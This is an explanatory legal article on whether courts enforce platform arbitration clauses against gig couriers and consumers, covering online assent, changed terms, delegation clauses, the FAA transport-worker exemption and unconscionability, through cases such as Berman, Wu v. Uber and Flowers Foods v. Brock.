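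Reversals do set a minimum for the number of errors, however, and TikTok's is hard to reconcile with its reported accuracy. The trade publication Global Dating Insights reported that later checks had confirmed 97.6% of TikTok's automated decisions. TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026. If the previous half-year was similar, an error rate of 2.4% would mean roughly 2.5 million wrong removals, yet TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints. The complaints may cover much more than removals, such as account restrictions. If they don't, the accuracy figure is too high. There is some reason to suspect this, because TikTok's *DSA Transparency Report* (2023) used the outcomes of user appeals as the relevant measure of its automated systems, and that measure can miss every mistake that nobody contests.

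Companies can also change the success rate of appeals by changing which ones reach moderators. *AppealMod* tested a system on a large Reddit forum that asked banned users for more information before a moderator saw their appeal. Many gave up, and moderators saw only about 30% of the appeals, but they granted roughly as many as in the comparison group. The success rate among appeals that moderators saw more than tripled, even though the original bans had not changed. Counting duplicate appeals has a smaller effect. Tumblr's owner, Automattic, reported approving 42% of user appeals, or 47% without the 865 duplicates.

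Account closures are the decisions most like the courier's, but they have the least outside evidence. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspended accounts, but by the end of March 2026 platforms had given it the material it needed to decide fewer than 150. It overturned the suspension in 35% of those. When a platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default, without anyone examining whether the suspension was justified. These default decisions aren't binding. They made up 72% of all the centre's rulings in the year to March 2026, and probably explain much of the 85.5% success rate that Maynard found for users across all the EU's outside dispute bodies.

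## Checking whether the user agreed to the clause, including after a change of terms

If the platform rejects the appeal and the courier sues, the company will usually file a motion to compel arbitration, asking the judge to send the case to an arbitrator. The judge can grant the motion only if the courier agreed to the arbitration clause, which the company has to prove. Judges decide this under state contract law, as they would decide whether someone agreed to a lease.

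A judge decides whether a courier agreed to the arbitration clause, even if the contract has a delegation clause. The delegation clause is part of the contract, so it can't bind a courier who never entered into that contract. An arbitrator may, however, get to decide complaints that the terms are unfair.

### Notice and an act of agreement

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states including California and Washington, set out its test for online contracts in *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022). A company can win by showing actual notice, meaning that the user really knew about the terms. Otherwise it has to prove two things:

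- The site gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, in a size and format that a reasonably careful internet user would have seen.
- The user did something, such as clicking a button or ticking a box, that clearly showed agreement.

The company doesn't have to prove that the user read the terms. A courier who ticks the box to accept them without opening the link has still made a contract.

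A user's own words can prove actual notice. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* (2026) mentions two suits in which plaintiffs suing X or its affiliates conceded that they had seen the terms, and the courts enforced them. In the Freedom Financial case, the defendants argued that the plaintiffs' testimony showed actual knowledge, but only after losing their motion, and the trial judge refused to consider the argument. A courier who quotes the terms in an appeal gives the company similar evidence.

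### What judges look at on the screen

Courts sort online contracts by the way the user accepts them. The table follows the definitions in the Ninth Circuit's *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025).

| Type | How the user accepts | What courts usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Scrollwrap | Scrolls through all the terms, then clicks to agree | Enforce it |
| Clickwrap | Sees the terms in a pop-up and ticks a box or clicks to agree | Enforce it |
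| Sign-in wrap | Signs up or continues on a page that links to the terms and says that doing so means agreement | Examine the screen closely |
| Browsewrap | Simply uses the site, which has a link to the terms somewhere | Refuse to enforce it |

Judges don't all define these types in the same way. Goldman (2025), in *The Ninth Circuit Has a Lot to Say About Online Contract Formation*, calls the classification "trash" and wants courts to abandon it. The label matters less than the details of the page. Judges look at the size and colour of the notice, its distance from the button, and whether the link looks like a link. They also consider whether the user was starting a lasting relationship, since someone opening an account has more reason to expect terms than someone making a single purchase.

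The plaintiffs in *Berman* had visited websites that offered gift cards and free samples. Each page had a large green button for continuing. Above it, a line in tiny grey type stated that the user agreed to terms that included mandatory arbitration. The links were underlined but were the same grey as the surrounding text. The court found the notice too hard to see. It also found that clicking the button didn't show agreement, because nothing on the page explained that clicking meant agreeing to the terms. The words "mandatory arbitration" didn't help the company, since the question was whether the users had agreed to any terms at all. The court suggested fixing the second problem by adding a sentence telling users that by clicking "Continue" they agree to the terms.

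ClassPass, which sells access to gyms and fitness classes, lost because each of its three sign-up screens had a different fault. On the first, the notice came below a button for signing up with Facebook, which Katherine Chabolla had no reason to use. The second stated that "by signing up" she agreed to the terms, but its only button read "Continue". On the third, the words "I agree to the Terms of Use" appeared above a button marked "Redeem now". Only the first screen stated which click meant agreement, and its notice was the one users were most likely to miss. The majority wouldn't combine the notices, because "three faulty notices do not equal a proper one". Judge Bybee dissented, pointing out that Chabolla had passed three notices and clicked three times. He warned that the ruling would force internet services to change designs the court had previously approved.

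A federal judge in California applied the same test on 22 October 2026 in *Rose v. X.AI*, a proposed class action over automatic renewals of SuperGrok, a paid version of the Grok chatbot. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force Arbitration in SuperGrok Auto-Renewal Class Action* (2026) describes the order in detail. Devin Rose opened a free Grok account in March 2025 and bought a subscription that July. Judge Noël Wise accepted that a person opening an account would expect terms to apply. But the notice of the terms was at the bottom of the sign-up page, well below four sign-up buttons. Rose had chosen the second button, for signing up by email, and had no reason to read further. The judge therefore refused to send the case to arbitration.

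Wise also adopted the reasoning of *Skaggs v. X.AI*, in which another judge had examined an identical screen in August. Its links were white and underlined, beside light grey text on a black background. According to PPC Land, the judge found the difference in colour too slight, especially as other white text on the page was not clickable. Grok's chat screen, which treated sending a message as agreement, also failed because its notice was far below the box where users typed and its links weren't underlined.

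Courts disagree about how strictly to judge sign-in wraps. In April 2025 the Ninth Circuit again refused to enforce one, in *Godun v. JustAnswer*, but one judge urged the court to rethink its approach, according to the law firm Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements* (2025). *Circuit Courts Provide Contrasting Perspectives on the Enforceability of Sign-In Wrap Agreements* (2025), from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, compares these rulings with *Dhruva v. CuriosityStream*, in which the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia and neighbouring states, sided with the company. The same sign-up page could therefore bind a user in Virginia but not one in California.

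A user who defeats a motion to compel arbitration can still lose in court. In September 2026 a federal judge in California found that users of a parking app hadn't agreed to arbitrate, but dismissed their suit because they hadn't adequately alleged deception or injury (Mealey's, *Judge Denies Arbitration, Dismisses Suit Against Parking Payment App Companies*, 2026).

The argument over assent can also take years. A company that loses the motion can appeal immediately, and under *Coinbase v. Bielski* (2023) a federal trial judge must pause the case until that appeal ends. A user who loses generally has to go through the arbitration before appealing. The *Berman* suit began in 2018, and the appeals court ruled on assent in 2022. In *Murphy v. Roblox Corporation* (2026), a case that began in 2023, a federal judge in Southern California was still deciding whether one of the plaintiffs had to arbitrate.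 Two years without work would cost the courier $72,800.

Arguments about sign-up screens probably help shoppers more than couriers. Couriers who sign up to earn money through an app expect a continuing relationship, and if the app makes them tick a box beside a link to the contract, courts will usually enforce the contract. A courier may have a better argument that they did not agree to a later version of the terms.

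### Whether an email and continued use are enough

Amazon Flex pays people to deliver parcels and groceries in their own cars. In the Ninth Circuit's *Jackson v. Amazon.com* (2023), nobody disputed that a driver, Drickey Jackson, had accepted the programme's terms when he joined in 2016. Under those terms, Amazon could make changes by giving notice, and drivers agreed to the changes if they then kept delivering or even opened the app. Amazon told the court that it had emailed new terms to drivers in October 2019 and that Jackson had kept working.

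The company produced neither a copy of the email nor proof that Jackson had received it, and the court held that the 2016 terms still applied. Continued work could show agreement only if the driver had notice of the change. The judges contrasted this with two earlier cases in which companies had stronger proof of notice. Uber had emailed users the new terms and explained that further use would mean agreement. Facebook had announced its update in the subject line of an email, linked to the new terms and put a notification in users' News Feeds.

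An email can therefore be enough if the company can prove what was in it and that the user received it. In *Jennifer Miller v. Amazon.com* (2023), which involved other drivers, the Ninth Circuit found that most of the plaintiffs had accepted Amazon's 2019 terms by working or using the app after they received its October 2019 email. Amazon still couldn't enforce its arbitration clause in that case, for reasons connected with the FAA's exemption for transport workers.

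Showing that a user didn't agree to new terms helps the user only if the earlier terms were better for them. Jackson accused Amazon of spying on drivers' private Facebook groups, and two of the three judges held that this claim had too little to do with the contract to fall under the 2016 arbitration clause. Under the 2019 version, an arbitrator would have decided whether the clause covered the claim. Disputes over deactivations or payout holds are much more closely related to the contract, so both versions would probably cover them.

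New York's highest court reached the opposite result on stronger evidence in *Wu v. Uber Technologies* (2024). In January 2021, Uber emailed millions of users that its terms would change, including the arbitration agreement. Emily Wu opened the email, and when she next opened the app, a pop-up blocked it until she ticked a box stating that she had reviewed and agreed to the terms, and pressed "Confirm". The court held that this was a valid clickwrap contract, whether or not she had opened the link to the terms.

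The two decisions are compatible, because Uber could prove both the notice and the act of agreement. The New York court didn't need to decide whether continued use alone would have been enough, so it left that question open. Uber had shown that Wu took more than 50 rides after accepting the new terms, 19 of them after the company demanded arbitration.

Our hypothetical courier can't accept new terms by making deliveries while the account is closed, but opening the app could be enough under a clause like the one in the 2016 Flex terms. A courier who logs in to check on an appeal might also see a pop-up like Uber's and tick the box to get past it.

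### Changes that reach past disputes and pending lawsuits

Wu already had a lawsuit against Uber when she ticked the box. In July 2020 an Uber driver had let her out in the middle of a road in Brooklyn, where another vehicle hit her, and she sued that November. The new terms covered personal injury claims that arose before she accepted them and made no exception for cases already in court.

Wu argued that she would never knowingly have agreed to give up a pending suit, and that Uber's messages hadn't told her she would be doing so. The majority treated this as a challenge to enforcing one term, since she had plainly accepted the contract as a whole. The delegation clause sent such challenges to the arbitrator, and Wu hadn't specifically attacked that clause. Judge Rivera, in dissent, thought that taking an existing lawsuit out of court was important enough to require its own notice. The dissent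 gives a better account of what an ordinary passenger would have understood from a general update. But the majority didn't rule that Uber's conduct was fair, and Wu could still make her argument to the arbitrator.

Judges have more control when the pending case is a class action. The staffing company TEKsystems was defending a proposed class action over overtime pay when it introduced mandatory arbitration in December 2023, more than 22 months after the suit began. Employees who stayed in their jobs into January automatically accepted it. Those in the proposed class could opt out by 9 January 2024 to stay in the lawsuit, although one email gave the deadline's year as 2023. The company also told them that class actions were wasteful and mostly enriched lawyers. Of the 164 employees who received the opt-out form, 41 returned it.

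In *Avery v. TEKsystems* (2026), the Ninth Circuit upheld the trial judge's refusal to enforce the new arbitration agreement against class members. Under the federal rules, people normally belong to a certified class unless they ask to leave, but TEKsystems had set up the agreement so that employees who did nothing would drop out. The court also found the company's emails misleading. The agreement's delegation clause didn't stop the judge from deciding the issue. The judge's power to refuse enforcement comes from the rules for class actions, so it would be of little use to someone who sues alone, as Wu did, or to a courier who hasn't sued yet.

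Old and new contracts may also conflict over who decides whether a dispute goes to arbitration. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had a user agreement that left that decision to an arbitrator, but the rules of a later sweepstakes sent disputes to California courts. In *Coinbase v. Suski* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a judge must decide which contract governs when two contracts conflict in this way. The decision was unanimous, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Courts Must Decide Conflict Between Arbitration Delegation Clause* (2024). Justice Gorsuch added that the parties could agree to let an arbitrator settle even this question, according to the law firm Taft's *Supreme Court Federal Courts Not Arbitrators Determine Which of Conflicting Contracts Governs*. Companies may therefore try to write that into their terms.

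### When the company can rewrite its own promise

A contract needs a real commitment from each side. If a company can withdraw its promise to arbitrate whenever it likes, the promise may be illusory, meaning that it doesn't commit the company to anything. Suppose the courier starts an arbitration and seems likely to win. If the company could end the arbitration that day by posting new terms, the clause would bind only the courier.

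A federal judge in Texas accepted this argument in *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009). Customers had clicked to accept Blockbuster's terms, but the judge held that the arbitration clause was illusory because the video-rental company could change the terms at any time and nothing stopped it from applying a change to earlier disputes. In *In re Zappos.com* (2012), which followed a data breach at the online shoe shop, a federal judge in Nevada found that customers had never agreed to terms available only through a link on the website. The judge added that the clause was illusory in any case, because Zappos could drop arbitration when it chose while holding customers to it.

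These are trial-court rulings, so other judges are free to disagree. Companies can also answer the argument by limiting their own power to change the terms, as the employer did in *In re Halliburton* (2002). The Texas Supreme Court upheld its arbitration programme partly because the company couldn't change the rules for disputes it already knew about. In California, courts often save a one-sided clause by reading in a duty to use the power fairly and in good faith. A company can also have the arbitrator decide whether the terms are illusory, as Uber did expressly in the delegation clause of Wu's contract.

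Consumer-protection law may also limit how companies change their terms. In February 2024, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, warned that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to loosen its data practices, for example by using customers' data to train AI, and to reveal this only through a hidden, retroactive amendment to its terms. The staff cited completed enforcement cases, including those against Gateway Learning, which sold reading programmes, in 2004 and the genetic-testing company 1Health.io in 2023.

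The FTC's warning was about data, not arbitration clauses, and it wasn't a binding rule. The same reasoning could apply if a company quietly took away customers' access to court for past disputes. But customers can't sue under the FTC Act, so the agency would have to bring that case.

### Amazon's email of 14 August 2026

Amazon has stronger evidence for its August change than it had in *Jackson*, because the text of the email is known and discloses the new clause. Amazon would still need to show that the particular customer received the email. If the customer opened and read it, Amazon would have a good argument for actual notice.

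Proving agreement could be harder, because Amazon relied on continued use alone. Under the *Berman* test, an ordinary action shows agreement only if the company has explained that the action will count as agreement. A customer who places an order a week after the email may therefore have accepted the new terms, provided Amazon made clear that ordering would have that effect. Amazon can argue that its earlier terms already let it make changes at any time, but the Flex contract contained a similar power, and the court in *Jackson* still required proof of notice.

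The same-day timing matters most for people who used Amazon before they could have seen the email. An order placed at 8 a.m. can't show agreement to changes emailed at noon. A Prime membership that renews automatically is also weak evidence of agreement, because the customer does nothing. The short notice matters less for someone who read the email and kept shopping for months. Amazon might cite *Doe v. X Corp.* (2025), in which a court enforced a changed clause, but PPC Land reports that X had displayed a banner for a month. Washington law governs most disputes with Amazon, so rulings that apply California law would guide a judge but not settle the matter.

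If a customer successfully challenges the August terms, the previous terms would apply and the dispute would go to the King County courts. That could be worse for someone with a small claim who lives far away, but it would help a class action, because the earlier terms didn't include the class-action waiver.

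## Checking whether a court will enforce the clause

If the judge finds that the courier accepted the arbitration clause, the courier can still argue that the court shouldn't enforce it. A judge normally takes the remaining questions in this order:

1. Does the judge or an arbitrator decide the other questions?
2. Does the FAA cover this person's contract?
3. Is the clause unconscionable, meaning unfair both in how the company imposed it and in what it contains?
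4. If parts of it are unfair, can the judge remove them and enforce the rest?
5. Does a statute keep this kind of claim out of arbitration?

The order matters, because a judge who leaves the first question to an arbitrator never reaches the third or fourth.

### Who decides

The leading case on delegation clauses is *Rent-A-Center v. Jackson* (2010). Antonio Jackson sued his employer for race discrimination. The delegation clause in his arbitration agreement gave the arbitrator exclusive authority over disputes about the agreement's enforceability, and Jackson argued that the whole agreement was unconscionable. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court treated the clause as a separate agreement within the larger one. A judge had to enforce the clause unless Jackson challenged it specifically, and he had challenged only the agreement as a whole.

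A courier therefore has to explain why it is unfair for an arbitrator to decide the preliminary question, which is harder than showing that arbitration as a whole is unfair. A limit on document exchange, for example, might ruin a courier's case over a fraud score but do less damage to an argument about whether a contract term is valid. Justice Stevens, who compared the majority's method to Russian nesting dolls, argued in dissent that a person who calls the whole agreement unfair has necessarily challenged the delegation clause too. Few people without a lawyer would guess that they have to challenge that clause specifically.

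Reuben Okogun, an Uber driver who represented himself, alleged that Uber had closed his account over false claims that he had been arrested and had low ratings. In *Okogun v. Uber Technologies*, Judge Burroughs (2026) found that Uber's contract plainly left disputes about the arbitration provision's "enforceability, revocability or validity" to an arbitrator. Okogun had offered no ground for undoing the contract, so she left those disputes to the arbitrator.

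A challenge aimed specifically at the delegation clause can succeed. The Ninth Circuit found such a clause unconscionable in *Heckman v. Live Nation Entertainment* (2024), a case brought by ticket buyers. It upheld a similar finding against a mobile-game company in *Pandolfi v. Aviagames* (2025), but that ruling is unpublished and doesn't bind later courts.

The company also has to show that the delegation was "clear and unmistakable". Courts disagree about whether a contract meets this standard by merely adopting an arbitration organisation's rules that let the arbitrator decide. Benardo (2026), in *Recent developments in employment arbitration law*, contrasts two rulings. In *Sandler v. Modernizing Medicine* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that adopting such rules is enough. In *Villalobos v. Maersk* (2025), a California appeals court held that it wasn't, because the worker would have learned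 of the delegation only by opening the lengthy rules and finding the relevant one.

Whether a case is heard in state or federal court can therefore affect the result, and the company sometimes gets to choose. Jonathan Mandeng, a former Uber driver, sued in a local court in Washington, D.C., over wages he said the company had withheld. He asked for $150,000, according to Midpage's summary of *Mandeng v. Uber Technologies* (2025). That exceeded the $75,000 threshold for moving this kind of case to federal court, so Uber was able to move it there, and the federal court ordered arbitration. A courier claiming $4,840 under state law would normally stay in state court.

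Arbitrators who receive these questions can give opposite answers about the same contract. In *O'Dell v. Aya Healthcare Services* (2026), which Benardo also describes, four workers at a healthcare staffing agency went to four arbitrators, and two found the agreement enforceable while two didn't. The trial judge applied the two rulings against enforcement to another 255 workers, but the Ninth Circuit reversed because each worker had agreed to a separate decision.

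### Whether the FAA covers the courier

Section 1 of the FAA exempts the employment contracts of sailors, railway workers and "any other class of workers engaged in foreign or interstate commerce". In *New Prime v. Oliveira* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a judge must first decide whether this exemption applies, even if the contract has a delegation clause, because a court can't use the FAA to enforce a clause in a contract that the FAA doesn't cover.

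The Court has considered the exemption four times since 2019 and sided with the worker each time. The Supreme Court's *Flowers Foods v. Brock* (2026) reviews the first three:

- *New Prime* held that "contracts of employment" include those of independent contractors, which is how most platforms classify their couriers.
- *Southwest Airlines v. Saxon* (2022) held that an airline worker who loaded and unloaded cargo was exempt, although she never crossed a state line on the job.
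- *Bissonnette v. LePage Bakeries* (2024) held that the worker's employer doesn't have to be in the transport industry.

Angelo Brock delivered bread and cakes for Flowers Foods from a Colorado warehouse to shops around Denver. When he sued over underpayment, the company argued that, to be exempt from the Federal Arbitration Act, a worker must either cross a state line or handle a vehicle that does. On 28 May 2026 all nine justices rejected that rule.

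Justice Gorsuch imagined three drivers carrying a shipment of cakes in turn. The first drives it to the state border, the second moves it ten feet across, and the third delivers it. Under the company's rule, only the second driver would be engaged in interstate commerce, though the customer's order depended on all three. The test is whether the worker plays a direct, necessary and active part in moving goods across borders, and a driver who covers only the last leg can meet it.

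The decision leaves open when an interstate journey ends. In *Rittmann v. Amazon.com* (2020), the Ninth Circuit asked whether goods had reached their intended destination. Under that test, a parcel ordered from a warehouse in another state is still travelling when an Amazon Flex driver carries it to the door. A restaurant meal begins its journey at the restaurant, and in *Immediato v. Postmates* (2022) the First Circuit, which covers most of New England, held that couriers carrying takeout within a state weren't exempt. The Supreme Court cited both cases without choosing between them.

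| Work | Typical trip | How courts treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel delivery | Last leg of a shipment from elsewhere | Often exempt, and *Flowers Foods* strengthens the argument |
| Restaurant delivery | Starts and ends in one area | Usually not exempt |
| Grocery delivery | From a local shop that already had the goods in stock | Unsettled, with a weaker case than for parcels |
| Ride-hailing | A passenger's local journey | Usually not exempt |

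After the ruling, Bloomberg Government's *Justices’ Ruling Will Help Gig Workers Take Companies to Court* (2026) similarly concluded that it helps Amazon Flex drivers but that many Instacart and DoorDash workers can't count on it. For ride-hail drivers, courts have looked at how often the work crosses a border. A federal judge in Florida found that only about 2% of Uber drivers' trips were interstate, too few for an exemption, according to the U.S. Chamber's *Federal judge rules in-state Uber drivers not exempt from arbitration* (2021). A federal court in New York also sent drivers to arbitration in *Davarci v. Uber Technologies* (2021).

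If our courier delivers only meals, the FAA probably applies. A courier who carries parcels from a distribution centre has a good chance of avoiding it. The case is harder if the app mixes the two, because the statute exempts a "class of workers", and the company will argue that the class mostly carries meals. Couriers who set up a company to receive their pay may also fall outside the exemption. The Ninth Circuit has held that a contract between two businesses isn't a contract of employment, but the Second Circuit, which covers New York, has applied the exemption to some one-person corporations.

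### How federal law protects class-action waivers

Where the FAA applies, it displaces conflicting state law. The Supreme Court's most important use of this rule came in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). AT&T had advertised phones as free but charged Vincent and Liza Concepcion $30.22 in sales tax. At the time, California courts refused to enforce a class-action waiver in a standard consumer contract if the sums at stake were small and the customer accused the company of deliberately cheating large numbers of people. The Court held that the FAA displaced California's rule.

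The Court held, five to four, that the FAA preempted the California rule. Section 2 lets courts apply defences that apply to any contract, but Justice Scalia reasoned that a state can't use them to change the basic character of arbitration. He said class arbitration is slower and more formal, because the arbitrator must protect absent class members, and exposes the company to an enormous award with almost no right to appeal. He added that AT&T had promised customers at least $7,500 and double their lawyer's fees if they won more than its last settlement offer.

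Justice Breyer answered that California applied the same rule to class-action waivers in contracts without arbitration clauses, so it was treating arbitration agreements like other contracts. He thought the majority should have compared class arbitration with a class action in court. One class proceeding is more efficient than thousands of separate hearings on the same point. He also doubted that any lawyer would take a $30 case. The dissent has the stronger textual argument, since Section 2 doesn't mention individual procedure. The majority's point about appeals is harder to answer, because a mistaken award for a whole class could be ruinous.

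*Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018) extended this protection to employment. Workers argued that class-action waivers violated the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which protects employees' "concerted activities". Writing for another five-to-four majority, Justice Gorsuch held that this objection, like California's rule, attacked the one-to-one nature of arbitration. He also found nothing about class actions in the 1935 law and wouldn't read one federal statute as overriding another without a clear instruction from Congress.

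Justice Ginsburg replied that suing together is a concerted activity, and that employers had imposed the waivers on people in no position to refuse. She cited an employee who would have had to spend about $200,000 to recover $1,867 in overtime. Even if her view had prevailed, it would have helped couriers little where the law treats them as independent contractors, since the 1935 Act doesn't cover them.

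High costs of proof don't defeat a waiver either. In *American Express v. Italian Colors Restaurant* (2013), the Court enforced a waiver against merchants who needed an expert report costing at least several hundred thousand dollars to prove claims worth less than $40,000 each. The same rule would apply to a courier who can't afford an expert to examine a fraud model. The FAA's exemption matters partly because these cases don't stop a state from protecting group claims by workers whom the FAA doesn't cover.

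### Orders that protect the public

One state limit has survived. In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a contract that barred a customer from seeking a public injunction in any forum. Such an order mainly benefits the public and helps the person who sues only incidentally. The court reasoned that a private contract can't waive a law made for the public's benefit. Because this rule applies to contracts generally, the court held that the FAA didn't preempt it.

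In *Khan v. Coinbase*, the California Court of Appeal applied *McGill* to a platform's terms. Haamid Khan sued the cryptocurrency exchange to stop practices he called deceptive. *Coinbase can't force claim for injunctive relief into arbitration* (2025) reports that the trial judge found the order Khan wanted would benefit the public at large. The appeals court upheld the judge's refusal to send the case to arbitration.

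Uber lost a similar dispute on 4 November 2026. Riders alleged that its "upfront" prices were only estimates and that it frequently charged more. Santiago (2026) reports in *Uber's own fine print sinks its arbitration bid in pricing class action* that Uber argued an order would help only existing users of the app. The U.S. Chamber made a similar argument, that *McGill* shouldn't cover customised prices shown only to logged-in users, according to *Bogguess v. Uber Technologies* (2026), its page on what appears to be the same case. The court disagreed because anyone can sign up.

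Uber then asked the court to keep only the request for an injunction and send the riders' money claims to arbitration. Under Uber's contract, if a court struck down the class-action waiver, any affected "claim" would go ahead in court. "Claim" could mean a whole legal claim or just one form of relief. The judges applied the rule that courts read unclear wording against the party that wrote it, so the money claims stayed in court too. Uber objected that federal law required the judges to resolve doubts in its favour. The court answered that arbitration depends on consent and that it was holding Uber to its own contract.

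The courier would have a harder time relying on *McGill*. An order to stop closing accounts based on a score alone would mainly protect people who already work through the app, so it looks like private relief for a group. A claim that the platform misled the public when it advertised for couriers would fit the rule better.

### What makes a clause unconscionable

State law sets the test, and most states look for two kinds of unfairness. Procedural unconscionability is unfairness in how the company obtained agreement, such as through pressure or hidden terms, and substantive unconscionability is unfairness in the terms themselves. California requires both, but a large amount of one makes up for a small amount of the other.

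When Evangelina Yanez Fuentes applied to work at a car dealership, she received an arbitration agreement in print so small and blurry that it was "nearly unreadable", according to Proskauer's *“Nearly Unreadable” Arbitration Agreement May Be Unconscionable*. She sued after the dealership dismissed her while she was on leave for cancer treatment. In *Fuentes v. Empire Nissan*, decided on 2 February 2026, the California Supreme Court held that hard-to-read print counts only as procedural unfairness, because it does not make the terms themselves unfair. Seyfarth's *California High Court Says Contract Illegibility Warrants Increased Substantive Scrutiny* (2026) explains that courts must still examine such terms closely and resolve ambiguities against the drafter.

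The court also held that the lower-court judges had wrongly relied on a presumption in favour of arbitration. It left the trial court to decide whether the agreement was enforceable. The Chief Justice dissented and, Ettinger (2026) reports, would have ordered arbitration. The crucial issue may be whether the agreement is one-sided. According to Benardo, the justices read it together with two confidentiality agreements and found that the employee had to arbitrate the claims she was likely to bring, while the dealership could take its likely claims, such as those over trade secrets, to court.

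A courier can look for the same imbalance. Amazon's customer terms let "either side" go to court over intellectual property, but the company is far more likely to need that exception. A platform that already holds the courier's $640 also has the advantage of not needing to sue anyone to keep it, which a court comparing each side's access to the courts could miss.

Luis Salazar had less success arguing procedural unfairness. He preferred Spanish and said he had little time to review the English documents he signed when he applied to CN Motor. Anderson, Bjork and Maatman report in *California Court Of Appeal Severs Overbroad And One-Sided Terms* that the appeals court found only a low degree of procedural unfairness in *Salazar v. CN Motor* (2026). Salazar hadn't told the company about any difficulty with English, and the time pressure he described related to papers he signed later. The agreement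 also had capitalised warnings and a readable 11-point font.

Courts elsewhere can be even less receptive to challenges. Anderson's colleagues at Duane Morris describe an April 2026 Colorado ruling about arbitration terms on parking-lot signs, in which the judge concluded that drivers who disliked the terms "could have parked somewhere else". That reasoning is much weaker for a courier who would have to find another source of income.

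A right to opt out of arbitration often helps the company enforce the clause. In September 2026 a federal judge in California sent fuboTV subscribers' claims against Disney to arbitration, partly because they could have opted out. But on 27 October 2025, in *Rios v. HRB Digital*, Judge Edward Chen of the same district refused to enforce H&R Block's clause. Users had accused the tax company of sharing confidential information through tracking technology on its website. Bloomberg Law's *H&R Block Unit Loses Bid to Arbitrate Meta Info Sharing Claims* (2025) reports that he found the clause unfair in both procedure and substance.

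H&R Block has appealed, mainly arguing that Chen disregarded binding precedent (Shaw, *H&R Block appeals ruling in tax data privacy class action*). The Retail Litigation Center has supported the appeal in a brief, summarised in RLC's *Rios v. HRB Digital* (2026). The brief argues that users could opt out, and that a rule sending a few test cases first is fair to everyone when thousands file. The opt-out is a reasonable answer to a complaint about pressure but a poor answer to a complaint about unfair content, because few people study arbitration terms before they have a dispute.

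Canada's Supreme Court took a broader view in *Uber v. Heller* (2020). David Heller delivered food through UberEATS in Ontario. His contract required disputes to go to mediation and then arbitration in the Netherlands. The fees due before any hearing were US$14,500, close to his annual income. Our courier would need more than 20 weeks' earnings to pay that. The majority found the clause unconscionable because Heller had no power to negotiate and the terms made his rights practically impossible to enforce.

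Canadian judges also normally let arbitrators decide first whether they have authority over a dispute. The majority in *Heller* made an exception where the cost of reaching the arbitrator would probably prevent the challenge from ever being decided. Under *Rent-A-Center*, an American worker would have to direct the same complaint about fees at the delegation clause itself. *Heller* is a less useful model for contracts like Amazon's, in which the company pays most of the cost and the hearing is local or by video.

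### Removing the unfair part

A worker can prove that terms are unfair and still end up in arbitration. Salazar's agreement covered disputes "of any nature", including some unrelated to his job, and protected a long list of the company's affiliates. To start a case, he had to deliver a letter in person to two managers, while the company could send him one. The appeals court found a high degree of substantive unfairness. It then struck out the unfair words, which it could do without rewriting the contract, and ordered him to arbitrate individually. The trial court still had to consider his objection to the class-action waiver.

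California courts don't always sever the unfair terms and enforce the rest. Benardo describes two 2025 rulings, *Silva v. Cross Country Healthcare* and *Gurganus v. IGS Solutions*, that refused to sever because unfairness ran through the whole agreement. The Ninth Circuit likewise let a judge discard the Aviagames clause, since its many defects suggested a "systematic effort to impose arbitration on the weaker party". The number of unfair terms is only a rough guide, because judges ask whether the unfairness is central to the agreement and whether deleting words would cure it.

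Aviagames (2026) asked the Supreme Court to hold that this approach to severance violates the FAA by treating arbitration agreements worse than other contracts. Rules that treat all contracts alike are safer from such a challenge. Slater, in *Why Collateral Terms in Your Non-Disclosure Agreement May or May Not Tank*, reports that a California court rejected Tesla's preemption argument against the rule that judges read related contracts together. Tesla still won its appeal, because the trial judge should have cut out the unfair terms.

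A court that removes only the unenforceable parts of a clause preserves the rest of the agreement, but gives companies little reason to write fair clauses. If a platform's harsh fee rule deters 99 couriers from bringing claims and a judge deletes it for the hundredth, the platform has still gained from writing it.

### Exempt claims and lost rights

Federal law lets a person who alleges sexual harassment or assault choose court despite an earlier arbitration agreement. A judge decides whether this exemption applies, even if the contract has a delegation clause. In *Quilala v. Securitas* (2025), a California court held that the exemption covers the entire case, including other claims, and that a person can invoke it just by filing in court. Only the person alleging the harassment or assault can use the exemption, so it doesn't help a courier whose account a platform closes after a customer's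 harassment complaint.

A clause that falls outside the FAA may still be enforceable, because the company can ask a court to enforce it under state arbitration law. From 1 January 2027, California's Assembly Bill 2155 will prevent this for agreements that the FAA's transport or harassment exemption makes unenforceable. Anderson's colleagues found no sign that the change applies retroactively, so an earlier dispute may fall under the old rules.

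A company can also lose its right to arbitrate by litigating for too long. In *Moore v. Club Exploria* (2026), a federal appeals court in Chicago refused to let a holiday-property company demand arbitration after years of litigation over marketing calls, even though up to 70% of the class might have agreed to arbitrate. The company should have raised the agreements while the parties were arguing over class certification.

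### A deactivated driver's case from start to finish

David Vanison drove for Uber for five years and completed more than 10,000 trips. In August 2024, Uber suspended him for two days after one customer reported unsafe driving and another reported that he seemed to be under the influence of drugs or alcohol. It did so again after another impairment report in December. In January 2025 it closed his account, citing unsafe driving. Human Resources Director's *Uber wins arbitration order in driver's race discrimination case* gives this history and reports that Vanison denied every allegation.

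He sued in September 2025 without a lawyer, claiming race discrimination and asking for back pay and lost wages. On 12 May 2026 Judge Timothy Kelly, a federal judge in Washington, D.C., ordered him to arbitrate.

| Question | What happened |
|---|---|
| Did Vanison agree? | He accepted the contract in 2019 and an update in January 2022, and didn't dispute it |
| Who decides the rest? | An arbitrator, under the 2022 delegation clause |
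| Does the FAA exempt him? | No ruling on this point is reported, and courts have usually decided against ride-hail drivers |
| Is the clause unconscionable? | He argued that it was, but the judge didn't reach the argument |
| Should the judge remove unfair terms? | Not reached |
| Does a statute exempt the claim? | The federal exemption for harassment and assault doesn't cover race discrimination |

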